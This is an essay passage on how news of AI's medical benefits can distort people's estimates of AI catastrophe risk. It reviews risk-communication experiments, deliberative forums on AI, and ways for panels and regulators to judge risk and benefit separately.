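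It is less clear how much the table itself contributes. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, point out that most earlier studies compared fact boxes with material whose content differed. They gave 2,305 people in Britain identical facts about either antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines, in a table or in prose. People who saw the table scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test, so a random reader of the table would outscore a random reader of the prose about 61% of the time. On a memory test some weeks later, that figure was about 53%. The table made no difference to which treatment people would recommend to a relative, or to how much they trusted the information.

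*Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, covers three other comparisons of tables with prose, which had mixed results. In a study about ear infections, people answered 85% of questions correctly with a table and 72% with prose. In two studies about cancer, the table made no significant difference.

Understanding the numbers should give some protection against spillover. Someone who knows that 1 in 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum has an estimate of that harm that doesn't depend on how much good the antibiotics do. But they might still call the drug "safe" because they like it. In the British experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people who saw a table gave higher estimates of side effects without becoming more concerned about them. Brick and colleagues asked people how effective and safe they thought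 the treatments were, but only before showing them the information, so their trial can't show whether the table weakened the link between those judgments.

### What an AI facts box would lack

A drug trial counts harms in people who took the drug and in similar people who did not. Researchers could make the same comparison for some uses of AI. A hospital could count missed tumours with and without a diagnostic system, and a facts box could report both numbers.

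There are no AI catastrophes to count, and no world without AI to use as a comparison. The available numbers are opinions, such as the median estimates of 5% and 10% from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. If "5 in 100" appeared in a table beside the number of missed tumours, readers could easily mistake it for a measurement. The table would need to show how far the estimates differ and where they came from.

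The benefit column has a similar problem, because a forecast that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease is also an opinion about something that hasn't happened. Such forecasts can be badly wrong even after a drug exists. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a facts box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The drug's two main trials, analysed together, found brain swelling and bleeding but no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning.

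### Giving both sides

A simpler approach is to always mention the dangers along with the benefits. This should help people keep examples of harm in mind when they hear a speech about cures. American rules already require something similar of prescription drug advertisements, which must present benefits and risks in a fair balance.

The risks have to be stated in the same message as the benefits. FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, a list of studies by the US drug regulator, describes four experiments with very short online advertisements. Few participants clicked on a link to further risk information when they first saw the advertisement, and participants were more likely to recognize a serious risk later if the advertisement had mentioned it. An AI company that promises cures in a post and links to a safety report should therefore expect most readers to see the promises but not the risks.

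Even when people can see both benefits and risks, information about one can affect how they judge the other. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* describes an experiment with mock websites for two drugs. People who watched a video about how an acid reflux drug works expected its side effects to be less serious than a control group did (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations). People thought a blood pressure drug would work better when its website displayed the risks less prominently (0.15 standard deviations).

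These results come closer to measuring conflation than anything in the fact box trials. They are small, though, and the second appeared on only one of the measures of how well the drug works and not at all for the acid reflux drug. The first may also have a sensible explanation, since knowing how a drug works can make it seem less mysterious and its side effects less alarming.

Presenting both benefits and risks could even encourage readers to combine them into one overall judgment. A reader who learns that AI might cure cancer and might escape human control could conclude that it has "pros and cons" and rate its risk as medium, without estimating how likely either outcome is.

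### Frequencies with a stated denominator

A leaflet can say that a side effect affects 10 out of every 1,000 people instead of calling it "rare". Asking readers for an answer in the same form should discourage net evaluations, because it is hard to subtract a drug's benefits from a count of people with liver damage. Brick and colleagues advise against the "1 in N" format, which people understand poorly. It is easier to compare 10 in 1,000 with 50 in 1,000 than 1 in 100 with 1 in 20.

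The format of a message can change how risky something seems. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports an experiment in which people who saw only a number rated a risk as higher when it was given as a frequency than as the equivalent percentage. The format made no significant difference for people who also saw a description of an individual. Changing perceived risk in this way would not help to separate it from perceived benefit.

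The format doesn't necessarily affect decisions either. For *Risk communication in clinical trials*, researchers described the risks of a trial to each patient in frequencies, percentages or words. After reading the first description, 35% of those who saw frequencies were willing to take part, compared with 33% for percentages and 36% for words.

For AI, the denominator is hard to define. "Five out of 100 worlds like ours" is vivid, but nobody has observed the other 99. It would be more accurate to say that half of the researchers surveyed put the chance at 5% or more. That statement has a real denominator, the number of researchers surveyed, but it doesn't measure how often disasters happen.

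### Asking about risk first

A survey can ask people how likely a catastrophe is before telling them anything about cures. Whichever explanation of spillover is right, their answer then can't be a response to the cures. Ganzach found that asking people about the risk of financial assets before asking about the return even reversed the usual inverse relationship between the two.

Asking about risk first keeps a new message about benefits from affecting the answer, but people still bring their own ideas about benefits to the question. In the Swedish survey by Skagerlund and colleagues, people who rated only the risks of 64 activities gave much the same average risk ratings as people who rated both risks and benefits, equivalent to within half a standard deviation.

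Having people write down a probability first also doesn't stop the message from changing their minds afterwards. A researcher could ask for the probability again at the end, but people who have just written "10%" may repeat it to seem consistent.

The order of the *information* is a separate matter, and presenting risks before benefits can make people more favourable. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) gave information about tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent breast cancer, to 663 women at high risk of the disease. Women who learned about the risks first viewed the drug more favourably than women who learned about the benefits first. The difference disappeared among women who were also told about competing health risks.

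*Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search* (Heard, Rakow and Foulsham, 2018) describes a similar result for aspirin. On a 100-point scale, patients' opinion of the treatment fell by 10.9 points if they read the risks last and by 5.2 points if they read the benefits last. One explanation is that when people give their opinion, they most easily remember what they read last.

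Heard and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 44 students reading tables of benefits and risks. The students usually read most of one list before turning to the other, even when the lists were side by side. They spent about half their time on the benefits when these came first and about 40% when the risks did. Each extra percentage point of time spent on the benefits went with a rise of 0.02 points in their rating of the treatment on a seven-point scale, so ten extra percentage points would correspond to a rise of only 0.2 points.

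These studies show that order affects people's overall opinion of a treatment. They don't show whether order changes how much perceived benefit affects perceived risk.

### More time, or a better task

If people fall back on their feelings when they have to answer quickly, giving them more time might help. The time-pressure experiment is only weak evidence for this. In one of the FDA's experiments, physicians who had limited time to read about a drug differed from others in their confidence in the data and in how credible they found the study. The summary includes nothing about whether they confused benefit with risk.

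Thinking more may not keep the judgments apart either. Among the Swedes in Sleboda and Lagerkvist's survey who most enjoyed thinking, judgments of benefit and harm had a strong inverse relationship. Sleboda and Lagerkvist also describe the research on expertise as inconclusive, because some studies found that experts and laypeople judged risks differently and others found no difference.

How people use the time may matter more. In King and Slovic's experiment, asking people to list and rank a product's risks and benefits before rating both roughly halved the correlation between the two ratings. This is the most direct evidence that any technique in this section reduces the inverse relationship. An AI version might ask readers to write down two ways AI could escape human control and two reasons it might not, before they estimate the chance that it will.

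### Saying it outright

A message about cures could include a sentence such as "This forecast is not evidence that AI will stay under human control." The sentence would be mainly for people who assume that any AI able to cure a disease must have passed strict safety tests.

People make this kind of assumption about drugs. According to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011), many American adults believe that regulators approve only extremely effective drugs without serious side effects. Researchers found that explaining the uncertainties might change which drugs people choose. The FDA also reports two studies in which a disclosure reduced misunderstanding of claims in cancer drug advertisements. Unless told, for example, people may not realize that a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

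But a disclaimer can backfire. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* includes a study in which some people read that a trial did not guarantee them any benefit. They were much more likely than other participants to believe that their condition would improve. Perhaps the statement drew their attention to the possibility of improvement. A sentence about cures and human control could have a similar effect, so it would need testing before anyone relied on it.

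The sentence also has to be true. Saying that a particular forecast gives no evidence about a particular danger is safer than saying that a benefit never changes the chance of harm. The second claim is false, because some benefits reduce other dangers and some require a more capable, and possibly more dangerous, AI.

### Message tests by organizations that want to change opinion

Two organizations have tested messages about AI to influence public opinion. The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank, advises advocates on how to present social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers them strategies to "shift the discourse" about AI. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilize the public to demand policies that reduce AI's risks.

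The FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 American adults in three experiments, in which some people read a short message and a control group read nothing. Most of the messages were about bias in AI, and several gave both sides, for instance saying that AI can serve the public good if people develop it properly. The questions covered understanding of bias, support for regulation and confidence that society could reduce bias. Among people who read a message comparing AI to an echo of powerful people's interests, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group.

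The researchers didn't ask participants how beneficial they thought AI was or how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the experiments can't show whether any message kept those judgments apart. Two messages about the people who design and run AI systems reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%. Readers who came to think that AI always depends on people might also have worried less about AI escaping human control, but the researchers didn't ask about that.

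*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the Seismic Foundation's test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

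This method ranks messages against one another. A message about extinction could persuade many people and still rank below one about jobs that they found more compelling. The study also had no control group, and people did not rate AI's benefits or estimate any probabilities. The results may help a campaign choose its topic, but they don't show whether people conflate AI's benefits with its safety.

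### A worked rewrite

Here is an invented statement from an AI company that mixes cures with reassurance:

> Our AI has already helped scientists find three promising drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and we expect AI to defeat most diseases within 20 years. Doctors in 2,000 hospitals use our system every day, and it passed all our safety tests before release. With millions of lives to save, we should press ahead instead of giving in to fear.

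The same facts look different as answers to separate questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What good has the system done? | It has helped scientists find three promising drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Doctors in 2,000 hospitals use it. |
| What good might AI do in future? | The company expects it to defeat most diseases within 20 years. |
| How often does the system make harmful mistakes? | The company gives no figure. |
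| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control? | The company gives no estimate. The system passed the company's safety tests, but the company does not describe them. |
| Should the work go ahead? | The company thinks so, because AI could save millions of lives. |

The table makes it easy to see that the company has not answered two of the questions. Fischhoff, the psychologist who led the 1978 survey, writes in *Risk*, a 1989 guide to public controversies, that people are bad at noticing such gaps on their own.

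Someone still has to decide which row each fact belongs in. The fact about the hospitals could go in the third row, because everyday use tends to reveal common mistakes, but not in the fourth, because such use reveals little about a one-off catastrophe.

The blank answers will also make some readers suspect that the company is hiding something, and those readers may raise their estimate of the danger for that reason alone. It would be fairer to fill the blanks with a range of outside estimates, including those of people who think the chance is close to zero.

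### Which side separation favours

AI optimists could object that a table like this helps those who warn about AI. If news of cures reassures people about catastrophe, a format that blocks the reassurance will leave them more worried. The table also gives a disputed possibility its own row, next to benefits that scientists and doctors have already seen.

One reply is that separation also applies to claims about risk, which can make AI seem less beneficial. Someone who has just read a frightening account of AI escaping human control would still have to judge its medical value from the medical evidence. In the replication with older technologies, the effect of risk information on perceived benefit was more than three times as large as the effect of benefit information on perceived risk. If the same were true of AI, a format that removed both effects would help the optimists more, although some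 of the fall in perceived benefit would be reasonable and should remain.

Separate questions could also make campaigns against AI's risks less persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of harm that has already happened, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They hope that concern about such harms will create demand for policies that also address the larger risks. Readers answering separate questions could see that such a story is a reason to protect teenagers from chatbots but is very little evidence about extinction.

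The complaint about giving catastrophe its own row is harder to answer, because a row can make a remote possibility look important even when carefully worded. The four-group experiment could measure this effect. If people who read about only a small benefit gave higher estimates of catastrophe after seeing the table than after reading the paragraph, the table would be making AI look more dangerous, whether or not it also reduced spillover.

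Separate answers won't settle every argument. Fischhoff writes that few controversies about risk are only about its size, and many are about who benefits or who holds political power. Two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether a private company should make the decision. He also warns that research on communicating risk can help people manipulate an audience, so he argues that researchers have a responsibility to make it equally available to all sides.

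## Group deliberation that judges risk and benefit separately

Ordinary discussion easily mixes judgments of risk and benefit. Democracy Technologies, which observed a 2023 forum on chatbots, describes a participant who called the idea of falling in love with a chatbot creepy, then added that it might do less harm than prostitution. A group that wants separate answers can control how each question is worded, who answers it, and in what order.

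Organizers have held several deliberations on AI since 2023, but none appears to have published the correlation between participants' ratings of AI's risks and benefits or tested a procedure for judging the two separately.

### Procedures that could help

A group can estimate the chance of harm before anyone mentions benefits. Members write their estimates privately, so that the first speaker's number doesn't influence everyone else's. They then discuss their reasons and write a second estimate. A fault tree, which Fischhoff describes, could help by setting out the events that would have to occur for a particular accident to happen. Engineers sometimes use these trees to calculate the overall risk of a power plant, but he warns that the results are usually imprecise. For AI, the main advantage of a fault tree would be to make members think about how a disaster could happen instead of how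 they feel about AI.

Organizers can also have separate panels judge risk and benefit, so that the people estimating the danger never hear claims about benefits such as cures. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes a related division of labour in which citizens decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, and specialists diagnose technical incidents.

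Members choosing among several options can score each one on benefit and on safety before deciding how much weight each criterion deserves. This makes it harder to raise an option's safety score just because it looks best overall.

Finally, people who disagree can name evidence that would change their minds. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate. Suppose a person gives AI a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because

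0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A person who says "I'd be much less worried if that happened" should therefore become a little more worried if it doesn't. Naming a crux also exposes conflation of benefit with safety, because someone who says that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would lower their estimate of AI risk has to explain why.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a health ministry asks 24 citizens whether to license an AI system that would run a drug laboratory by itself, designing molecules and ordering the materials to make them. The company that built it hopes to find a treatment for Alzheimer's.

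The organizers first define the harm as an accident or misuse involving the laboratory that kills at least 1,000 people within ten years. Without a definition, one member might estimate the chance of a chemical spill and another the chance of human extinction.

They then randomly assign 12 people to a risk panel and 12 to a benefit panel. The risk panel hears what the system can do, who can use it and how staff would shut it down. Nobody tells its members which diseases the laboratory would work on, though they will guess that the system is meant to do some good.

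The risk panel's private estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, with a median of 1%. The member who estimated 10% fears that someone will trick the system into making a toxin. The member who estimated 0.01% replies that suppliers check orders for dangerous materials. Everyone then writes a second estimate, and the organizers record the full range and the median.

These two members then look for a test that could change their estimates. They agree that outside testers should spend a month trying to make the system order restricted materials. If the testers fail, the more worried member will go down to 3%. If they succeed, the less worried member will go up to 1%. The two still disagree, but the ministry now knows which test is worth paying for.

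Meanwhile, the benefit panel estimates how many patients the laboratory might help and how soon. It also considers what would happen if the ministry refused the licence. *Particip-AI* (2024), a framework for surveying the public about future uses of AI, similarly asks about the harms and benefits of developing a technology and, separately, of not developing it.

The benefit panel learns that a smaller version of the system has assisted scientists for two years without placing an unapproved order. This came up as evidence of usefulness, but it also bears on safety, so the organizers send it to the risk panel in writing. Risk panel members may change their estimates if they write down how the fact affects the chance of the defined harm. The claim that the system could cure Alzheimer's would not justify a change, because it has no bearing on that chance.

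On the second day, the whole group scores three options from 0 to 10, where a higher safety score means a lower risk:

| Option | Health benefit | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with 80% weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System works alone | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| A person approves every order | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| No licence | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Members who agree on every score can still prefer different options because they give safety different weights. But if the thought of a cure leads them to raise the first option's safety score from 3 to 6, they count the same benefit twice, and the option wins because its total with equal weights rises to 7.5.

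Double counting distorts the total more for people who give safety more weight. In the replication with older technologies, each extra point of perceived benefit lowered perceived risk by about 0.2 points. At that rate, a one-point rise in the benefit score adds 0.6 to the total instead of 0.5 when benefit and safety have equal weight. When safety has 80% of the weight, it adds 0.36 instead of 0.2, which is nearly double.

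A weighted total also lets a large enough benefit outweigh almost any danger. Members who object to this could first set a maximum acceptable chance of the defined harm and reject any option that exceeds it.

After the vote, everyone privately estimates the risk again. If estimates have fallen among the people who voted for the licence, and nobody has recorded new evidence, those voters may again be treating the benefits as evidence of safety.

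### What happened when people deliberated about AI

The deliberations held so far separated risk from benefit much less strictly. Many used deliberative polling, in which a broadly representative group answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then takes the survey again. A control group takes only the surveys.

The most useful published results come from a forum on chatbots that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023, with 1,545 people in four countries. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report how many participants agreed with three statements about benefits, such as chatbots making people more creative, and five about harms, such as chatbots repeating biases in their training data. Averaging the changes for each country gives:

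| Country | Change in agreement with benefit statements | Change in agreement with harm statements |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +1.8 points | −2.5 points |
| Germany | +7.4 points | +3.4 points |
| Spain | +9.1 points | +3.3 points |
| United States | +4.9 points | +2.6 points |

In three of the four countries, participants became more convinced of both the benefits and the harms, so learning about one evidently didn't have to weaken belief in the other. But part of the increase may come from people who first formed an opinion during the forum. On one policy question, for example, the share of Americans answering "don't know" fell from 10.4% to 3.9%. The results are also averages for whole countries, so they can't show whether the individuals who came to see more benefit also came to see less harm, and they don't cover catastrophic harms.

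People's overall view of AI improved at this forum and at later ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. In all ten, the share of people who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points.

At the 2025 forum on AI glasses and similar devices, American participants became both more positive about AI and more cautious about it. The share of the 319 participants who saw a positive impact from AI rose from 38% to 47%. Over the same weeks, support for no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%, and opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. We would expect this if participants had judged the benefits and dangers separately, though people can want privacy rules without thinking that AI is especially dangerous.

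*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum on AI agents whose 503 American and Indian participants were similarly cautious. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if, for instance, a person had to approve each action. This kind of safeguard lowers the risk itself, so it is a good reason to accept a use that had seemed too dangerous.

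Citizens' assemblies involve fewer people and usually end with recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they viewed AI more favourably afterwards, according to an exit survey that 39 of them completed. Before the assembly, the organizers surveyed 734 people, asking separately about concerns and hopes. In that survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 49% were very or extremely enthusiastic about better health care.

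Those two questions are close to the ones raised when somebody answers a warning about AI with a promise of cures. With 734 people, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.10 between answers to the two questions.

The assembly chose its own five priorities, and loss of control was not among them, though its preamble called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. A group that sets its own agenda may therefore never estimate the risk of catastrophe.

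An earlier American assembly also had 40 members, who met online over eight days in October 2023, according to Brookings. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, says that they recognized trade-offs, such as better diagnosis in return for some risk of errors and discrimination. This suggests that people can think of AI as both useful and dangerous, but it doesn't show how well the members kept the two judgments separate.

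### Opponents who tried to find their disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute separated risk from everything else more fully by asking people who disagreed about AI to concentrate on the probability of catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views, held in April and May 2023. The 22 participants were split evenly between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The other two sceptics and all 11 concerned participants were specialists.

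The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The estimates moved very little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Even this change may have had causes other than the deliberation. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

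One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

AI's near-term economic effects were not a strong crux for either group. If participants had treated prosperity as evidence of safety, or as a warning that AI was becoming more powerful, economic forecasts should have mattered more to them. This is weak evidence that people can estimate catastrophic risk without relying on their views of AI's benefits. But the participants were unusually practised forecasters and specialists, so the result may not apply to a general audience.

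Some sceptics also distinguished the size of the risk from whether it was acceptable. One thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

For each of these projects, the published material allows the following:

| Project | What participants rated | Correlation between perceived risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Agreement with statements about benefits and harms, before and after | Not reported; would require each person's answers |
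| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025 forum | AI's positive impact and policies for AI glasses, before and after | Cannot be computed from the report, which has no matching rating of risk |
| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, AI agents | Acceptable uses of agents | Cannot be computed from the published summary |
| EPFL AI Center | Concerns and hopes before; overall view afterwards | Not reported; the 734 sets of survey answers would give it for the period before deliberation |
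| Zhang | No ratings of risk or benefit published in the account | Cannot be computed |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Probability of catastrophe, before and after | Not reported; the public data file covers forecasts about cruxes |

The data file is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*. Even if somebody now asked the participants to rate AI's benefits, 22 people would be too few to reliably detect a correlation much weaker than 0.57.

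### Ways that deliberation could make things worse

When most members of a group already lean one way, discussion often pushes them further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarization. A panel of AI enthusiasts might come to expect more cures and less danger from AI. That would strengthen the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

Supporters of deliberative polling reply that mixed groups with a moderator and balanced materials usually move closer together. Johnson reports in *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy* that participants in such polls on climate change and other contentious topics moved towards consensus across party lines, compared with a control group. The adversarial collaboration on AI did not polarize its participants either. But a group could reach consensus without judging risk and benefit separately, for example by agreeing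 that AI is safe because it is so beneficial.

Briefing materials may also be slanted. Meta helped run several of the forums, and AI became more popular at all of them. An advisory committee vetted the materials, but 20% of participants in the 2025 forum on AI glasses agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group. A more innocent explanation for at least some of the shift is that the forums led people to try AI. In the United States, the share who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% around the 2023 forum.

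An event about danger could move opinion the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey on existential risk from AI, given to the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after the event. A shift in either direction would not show whether the audience's beliefs had become more accurate.

One remedy is to have opponents write the briefing together, or write half each, and to give different groups different versions. The wording experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* could serve as a model. Participants answered questions about loss of human control and AI's overall effect on society before and after reading their briefing, so researchers could also use the data to check whether the two beliefs changed together.

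Splitting people into panels also means that whoever chooses the risk panel may largely determine its answer. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median risk estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to choose. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts from an earlier project and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Organizers could put both groups on the panel and publish the range of estimates.

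Members may also start to conflate risk and benefit again when they weigh everything together at the end. Recording their risk estimates beforehand can't prevent this, but it lets others see when it happens, and the ministry can use the earlier estimates. A member who still puts the risk at 1% and decides that a cure is worth it hasn't made this mistake.

Researchers could adapt the four-group test for message formats to check whether judging risk and benefit separately helps in deliberation. Half the discussion groups would use the separate procedure, and the rest would discuss everything together. With individual readers, the test would need about 1,600 people to detect the removal of all spillover. With deliberation it would need more, because group members influence each other. If answers within each group of ten had a correlation of 0.05, the test would need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times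 as many people, or about 2,300, which is 1.5 times the number who took part in the 2023 forum.

### How regulators divide the work

Governments already separate some judgments about risk from decisions to accept it. In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the dangers of a pesticide ingredient. The European Commission and member states then decide whether to approve it, so the Authority's scientists don't have to say whether better harvests justify the danger.

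The United States has tended to separate these questions within an agency rather than assign them to different organizations. In 1983, a National Research Council committee urged federal agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but did not recommend moving the assessors into a separate organization. FDA reviewers consider both the benefits and the risks of new drugs, using a structured table with a separate row for each.

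Critics say the two can't be fully separated. Fischhoff notes that ethical values are built into apparently technical terms such as "risk" and "benefit". For example, assessors who count deaths give a child and a 90-year-old equal weight, while those who count lost years of life give the child much more. Somebody has to choose between these measures before the science can begin.

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcomes and time period the question covers. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and the two groups' final estimates of its probability this century were 0.12% and 20%. When asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in human well-being, the groups gave medians of 30% and 40%. Someone who wanted to make AI look safer, or the experts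 more divided, could do so by choosing which question to ask.

Assessors also need to know what decision-makers might do. In the imaginary laboratory, the risk depends on whether a person approves every order, so the risk panel can't finish its work until somebody proposes that safeguard.

Both problems call for the citizens and the risk panel to take turns. Citizens could choose which outcomes count and which safeguards to consider, the risk panel could estimate the chance of those outcomes under each option, and the citizens could then decide what to accept. Other people's values would still shape the risk panel's questions, but the panel would not need to know how many diseases the AI might cure.
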